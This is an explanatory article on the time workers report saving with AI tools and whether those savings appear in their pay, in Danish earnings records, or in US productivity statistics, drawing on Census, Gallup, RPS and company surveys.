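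The gap between reported and real savings could also shrink. In METR's survey, its own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR's best guess is that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their answers because of it. If more workers hear about such results, reported savings could fall even while real savings rise.

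## What happens to the saved time, and does it raise output or pay?

Most workers who save time with AI say they spend it on other work. AI doesn't seem to have raised their pay, judging by Danish records up to the end of 2024, and US productivity figures show no clear gain either. If the Census answers were correct and all the saved time went into equally useful work, AI would have raised American output by a little under 2% in total.

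### What one worker could do with two hours

Suppose AI cuts a payroll clerk's weekly work from 40 hours to 38. She can go home earlier, take on more work, do the same work better, or lose the two hours to waiting and idleness. Statisticians can calculate labour productivity only from recorded hours and output, so whether they see her saving depends on how she uses it.

| What she does with the two hours | Hours recorded | Measured output | Measured output per hour |
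|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home, and her employer records 38 hours | 38 | Unchanged | Up 5.3% |
| Goes home, but her employer still records 40 | 40 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Does more work of the same kind | 40 | Up 5.3% | Up 5.3% |
| Does the same work more carefully | 40 | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged |
| Waits or idles | 40 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The 5.3% comes from dividing 40 by 38. That figure is optimistic for a clerk who takes on more work, because she was presumably already doing her most important tasks. If the extra tasks are worth half as much per hour as her usual ones, her output rises by 2.6%.

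Improvements in the quality of work are hard to measure. A payroll with fewer mistakes is worth more to the firm, but it adds to measured output only if the firm sells more or charges more as a result. Public services usually can't raise measured output this way. National accounts generally value free schooling at what it costs to provide, so a teacher who spends two saved hours writing better comments on essays adds nothing to measured output.

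If the clerk is paid by the hour and goes home after 38 hours instead of 40, she loses 5% of her pay, so she may prefer to find something else to do or slow down. A salaried clerk loses no pay by leaving early, and may have no reason to tell her manager.

In every row, she could tell the Census Bureau that she saved about two hours, so learning what happened to that time requires other surveys.

### What workers say they do with the time

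In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a study of how AI changes the working day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup surveyed 21,648 US employees, 32% of whom used AI at least several times a week, according to an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم.. هل تعرف لماذا؟*.

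Of these frequent users, 52% said they spent less time gathering information, 47% less time writing and 38% less time analysing data. The savings seem to come from work people do alone at a desk. Time in meetings stayed the same for 83%, and time with customers for 82%. Microsoft's experiment with Copilot also found that time in meetings didn't change.

Some of the saved time goes back into using AI. About one in five frequent users spent more time checking and correcting its output, and the same share spent more time learning the tools.

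Employers also seem to use some of the saved time by expecting more work. In organisations that had adopted AI, 29% of employees told Gallup that their employer now expected them to get more done, compared with 36% of frequent users. A third of frequent users felt they had to use AI just to keep up. This doesn't prove that AI raised the demands, since people with heavy workloads have more reason to use it often.

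*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports what Danish chatbot users said they did with the time they saved. 85% moved it to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Respondents could clearly give more than one answer, so the 85% is a share of people, not of hours. The figure for breaks and leisure is probably too low, because few people like to report idling, even in a confidential survey.

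In LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026), a survey of 3,001 professionals around the world, AI users reported putting 72% of the time they saved into other work. They said they saved 19% of their working week, or 7.6 hours in 40. That is more than three times the middle estimate for Americans in the Census survey who had used AI that week. The 72% may be more reliable than the 19%, because someone who exaggerates the total time saved could still be right about the share that went into other work.

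Doing more work in the saved time doesn't always mean doing more valuable work. BCG (2026), a consulting firm, found that 66% of the frontline employees who regularly use AI got little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved, and that more than half didn't put it into strategic work. BCG advises companies on this problem, so the survey also promotes its services. But the lack of guidance fits the finding in Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* that the benefits are concentrated in individual tasks and not in wider workplace systems. For example, AI may halve the time it takes to write a report without shortening the three-day wait for approval.

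### Company data on busier days

Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, got a different result when it commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 39% said they used the saved time to finish work earlier, 26% did additional tasks and 15% said little had changed.

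Part of the large gap between this 39% and Denmark's "fewer than 10%" may come from the wording. "Finished work earlier" could mean leaving at four o'clock or sending off a report on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, which someone could do while still working a full week. Hubstaff also didn't weight its results to match the workforce, while the Danish researchers checked theirs against official records.

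Like Gallup, the Hubstaff poll found rising demands. Forty-six per cent of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using AI, and only 5% said expectations had fallen.

ActivTrak, another company that sells software for monitoring work, records what people do on their computers. HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* reports that AI users spent more time on every category of work the company measured, with increases of between 27% and 346%. Time on email rose by 104% and time on chat and messaging by 145%. AI users' daily focus time fell by 9%, while other workers' hardly changed.

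These increases can't apply to the whole working day. A 27% rise on a day of 8 hours 53 minutes would add almost two and a half hours, but the average workday in ActivTrak's data shrank by nine minutes, to 8 hours 44 minutes. Since 80% of employees used AI tools, the other 20% would have had to work negative hours to produce that average. Either the categories cover only part of the day, or the two results come from different groups of people.

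*'The goal can’t simply be AI usage'* (Moore, 2026) reported research in which people using AI worked up to 90 minutes longer a day. The usual difference is smaller, since 90 minutes is the top of the range.

None of this shows that AI makes the working day longer, because nobody assigned the tools at random. A manager who has just taken over a second team, for example, has more email, longer days and more reason to try a chatbot. ActivTrak's comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the second team. Both companies also sell products to employers who worry about how their staff spend time.

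### The time AI costs other people

The Census estimate of hours saved counts workers who didn't use AI as saving no time, but some of them lost time because of it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 4% of Danish workers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots. Among teachers who had never used one, the share was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their pupils' AI use.

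In the Hubstaff poll, 53% of AI users said that at least once a month they received AI-assisted work from colleagues that needed substantial correction, and 45% spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing such work. That implies an average loss of at least 27 minutes a week per user, about a fifth of the 2.3 hours in the middle estimate of time saved by Census respondents who had used AI that week.

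That comparison mixes two surveys with different samples, and some of the reviewing would have happened anyway, since managers read their staff's drafts whether or not AI wrote them. But the Census answers clearly lean towards overstating the net time saved. Someone who spends a morning repairing a colleague's chatbot report may not count that time when she answers the Census question, and her colleague won't count it either.

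### Danish pay records

Denmark is the best place to check whether saved time leads to higher pay, because its tax authorities record everyone's monthly earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to link those records to surveys of chatbot use. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, including accountants, software developers, marketing staff, teachers and office clerks. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 workers to take the survey and got about 25,000 usable responses from 7,000 workplaces.

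Better-paid workers were more likely to take up chatbots, but chatbots didn't raise their pay. Users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than otherwise similar workers who weren't encouraged and didn't use them. Users without encouragement earned 4% more than that same group. Both gaps already existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

To remove such gaps, the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in users' pay since November 2022 with the change in similar non-users' pay. If both groups' pay rose by 6%, for example, the estimated effect of chatbots is zero, even if users earned more at the start. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown in parallel without chatbots, and the researchers also adjusted for differences in trend from before 2022.

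The estimated effects on earnings, recorded hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Workers therefore can't have received the full value of the saving in their pay, but they could have received half of it, a 1.5% rise. The 2025 version ruled out effects larger than 1%, which would leave room for at most a third of the saving.

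Even workers who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day saw no change in pay relative to non-users. The same was true of workers who used chatbots daily or had started by late 2023. An hour a day is about 13% of a 37-hour week, so if employers had passed on even a quarter of that saving, pay would have risen by more than 3%.

Workers' own answers match the records. When the researchers asked chatbot users whether the tools had affected their earnings, 97.7% said no. This is also self-reported, but people who overrate a tool would probably overstate its effect on their earnings.

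### Why pay might not follow

The simplest explanation is that workers overestimate the time they save, and Humlum and Vestergaard cite METR's trial with programmers as a reason to take this seriously. But overestimation doesn't fully explain the result, because even workers who believe they save an hour a day don't believe they are paid more for it.

Rigid pay doesn't explain it either. Danish teachers' pay depends on collective agreements, but software developers and marketing staff negotiate individually, and chatbots didn't affect their pay any more than they affected teachers' pay. The estimates for single occupations are less precise, so they could miss modest differences.

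Employers may not know that workers are saving time, or may see no reason to pay more for it if any employee can get the same help from a chatbot. Some workers may also be satisfied with an easier job. For example, an accountant who no longer dreads writing the monthly report might not ask for a raise.

Some of the saved time also goes to new work. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Roughly 42% of the new tasks involved producing content with AI, 35% involved checking its output or compliance with rules, and 26% involved fitting it into the workplace. Workers who reported larger time savings were more likely to report new tasks, so a worker can save time with AI and still have no free time.

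Workplaces didn't use the savings to cut staff hours. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use changed about as much as at other workplaces, and the estimates again ruled out effects above 2%.

Only people's choice of occupation changed. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased the time they worked in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job, relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them learn a better-paid job, but people often change occupation because they are offered more money, and the study compared these users with all employed people rather than with switchers who didn't use chatbots. There were too few switchers to raise the average pay of users.

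These records end in December 2024, 15 months before the Census survey, and the share of work hours that Americans say AI saves them has since grown by about half. The Danish study also can't show what happened to output, because its financial data on firms stop in 2022. Productivity could have risen, and the gain could have gone to owners or customers instead of employees.

### From hours saved to output

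Bick, Blandin and Deming also used their Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) to estimate the effect on output. They estimated that the 1.4% of work hours saved in November 2024 amounted to a 1.1% gain in productivity. They used what their St. Louis Fed post describes as a standard model of aggregate production, based on hours worked, hourly wages and time savings.

The textbook model of this kind is

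Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is the country's output, L is its labour, and K is its capital, such as machines, buildings and software. A is everything else that affects output, such as technology and organisation. The exponent 1 − α is labour's share of national income, about 0.6 in the United States. If AI lets people do more in each hour, L effectively grows while K stays the same. For small changes, output grows by 1 − α times the growth in L.

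Output grows by less than L because people need equipment as well as time. Bakers who shape loaves 5% faster won't sell 5% more bread if the ovens are already full.

With a labour share of 0.6, a saving of 1.4% of hours would raise output by only 0.84%. Weighting the saved hours by wages raises that estimate. The model uses a person's hourly wage to measure what an hour of their work produces, so an hour saved by a developer on $80 counts as much as two hours saved by a receptionist on $40. Well-paid occupations saved more time. In November 2024, workers in computer and mathematical jobs saved 2.5% of their hours, and those in personal services saved 0.4%. If weighting by wages raised the average saving from 1.4% to about 1.8%, multiplying by 0.6 would give the published 1.1%. The published calculation may differ in its details, but these two adjustments are enough to explain the difference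 between 1.4% and 1.1%.

Bick, Blandin and Deming also concluded that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. They had estimated that AI assisted 1.3% to 5.4% of all work hours, and they divided 1.1% by the middle of that range. They noted that the result is in line with the average from several randomised experiments. However, using the ends of the range instead would give anything from 20% to 85%.

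By the second quarter of 2026, the RPS figure had risen to 2.2% of work hours. Converting it at the same rate gives a productivity gain of about 1.7%. The middle Census estimate of 2.3% gives 1.8%, and the full range of Census estimates gives 1.5% to 2.3%. These are total gains compared with a world without AI, not gains per year.

The calculation assumes that workers know how much time they save and that they spend all of it on work as valuable as the rest of their week. Bick, Blandin and Deming point out that workers whose employers don't know about the saved time may spend it on leisure at work, which benefits them but doesn't raise output. If 72% of the saved time went into other work, as LSE and Protiviti found, and the rest went into leisure that employers didn't record, the 1.7% would fall to 1.2%. If workers also reported saving twice as much time as they really did, it would fall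 to 0.6%.

### What the national figures show

Total factor productivity, the A in the equation, is the best official-style measure for testing these estimates. It measures the growth in output that doesn't come from extra labour or capital. Labour productivity is a worse test during an AI boom because building data centres increases capital per worker, which raises output per hour even if chatbots don't help anyone work faster.

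Total factor productivity grew only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which took the figure from the San Francisco Fed. The figure leaves out changes in how intensively firms use staff and equipment, so a boom in orders wouldn't distort it much.

Over the same four quarters, the share of work hours saved in the RPS rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. At the conversion rate above, that increase of 0.6 percentage points should have raised productivity by almost half a per cent. Productivity growth from all sources was about a seventh of that.

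The savings could be real despite the mismatch. Something else could have lowered productivity by 0.4% in the same year, and statisticians often revise these numbers by more than that, so a gain of half a per cent might not be visible in one year's data. But this figure doesn't support the claim that AI already makes the economy noticeably more productive.

Economists disagree mainly about how much of the time workers save becomes extra output. Daron Acemoglu, in a forecast that Humlum and Vestergaard cite, expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity over ten years, or less than 0.7% in total. Workers' estimates already imply more than twice that. The forecast and the estimates could both be right only if most of the saved time never becomes extra output, or if workers greatly overestimate the time they save. Bick, Blandin and Deming instead treat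 the time savings as a gain that may be slow to appear, since most workers who used AI in 2024 did so without a formal decision by their firm.

### The J-curve

There is also a theory that a useful technology lowers measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology have to train people, rewrite procedures and connect the new system to the old ones. The statistics count the hours this takes right away but don't count a better procedure as output, so the benefit shows up only later.

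The payroll clerk's example shows how the dip can happen. With AI, she does 40 hours' worth of work in 38. If her firm sends her to three hours of AI training and planning meetings a week, she has 37 hours left, in which she does what used to take just under 39. Measured over the full 40-hour week, her output per hour falls by 2.6%, even though AI still speeds up her work as promised. When the meetings stop, her output per hour will be 5.3% above where it started.

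The evidence for a dip comes largely from factories, including research that CBS News cited in its report on the Census survey. Kristina McElheran, a University of Toronto professor who has studied the dip with colleagues, said in a July statement quoted by CBS that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms find the change especially hard.

However, factories may be a poor guide to offices. A manufacturer that installs a system to spot defects has to fit cameras, collect data and change how the line runs. An office worker can open a chatbot in a browser and save 20 minutes the same morning. The dip should be shallower for chatbots, but the later rise may also be smaller if firms never reorganise work around them.

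Humlum and Vestergaard think their results fit a J-curve, because Danish firms have put a lot of effort into training and oversight without any visible effect on pay or hours. The new tasks they found support this only in part. Fitting chatbots into the workplace, about a quarter of the new tasks, is mostly one-off work. Checking AI output and enforcing rules, about a third, will continue for as long as chatbots make mistakes. If much of today's extra work is checking and enforcement, firms will recover less of the lost time than a J-curve implies.

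The theory is also convenient for optimists, because productivity would look flat both at the bottom of the J and if AI did little. The usual precedent is computers, which the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to track whether output at firms that adopted AI early grows faster than at other firms.

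### What companies report

Executives talk about AI and productivity far more than they used to, but they mostly talk about the future. Three St. Louis Fed researchers collected about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies present their results to investors. The transcripts covered 5,198 US firms from 2000 to 2025, and the researchers used a language model to sort some 911,000 sentences about productivity. By the end of 2025, about 15% of sentences about productivity mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

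About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to gains still to come, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. If both shares held at the end of 2025, less than 1% of all productivity sentences described an effect of AI that had already happened or was under way, and about 20% described a past or current change that wasn't linked to AI.

Managers have good reason to tell investors about AI successes, so the shortage of reported successes is more informative than the optimism. It doesn't prove there are none, because a firm where 300 employees each save an hour a week might never notice, and an executive wouldn't mention it on a call. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Many of the firms had adopted generative AI, but few saw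 much effect on employment or revenue per worker.
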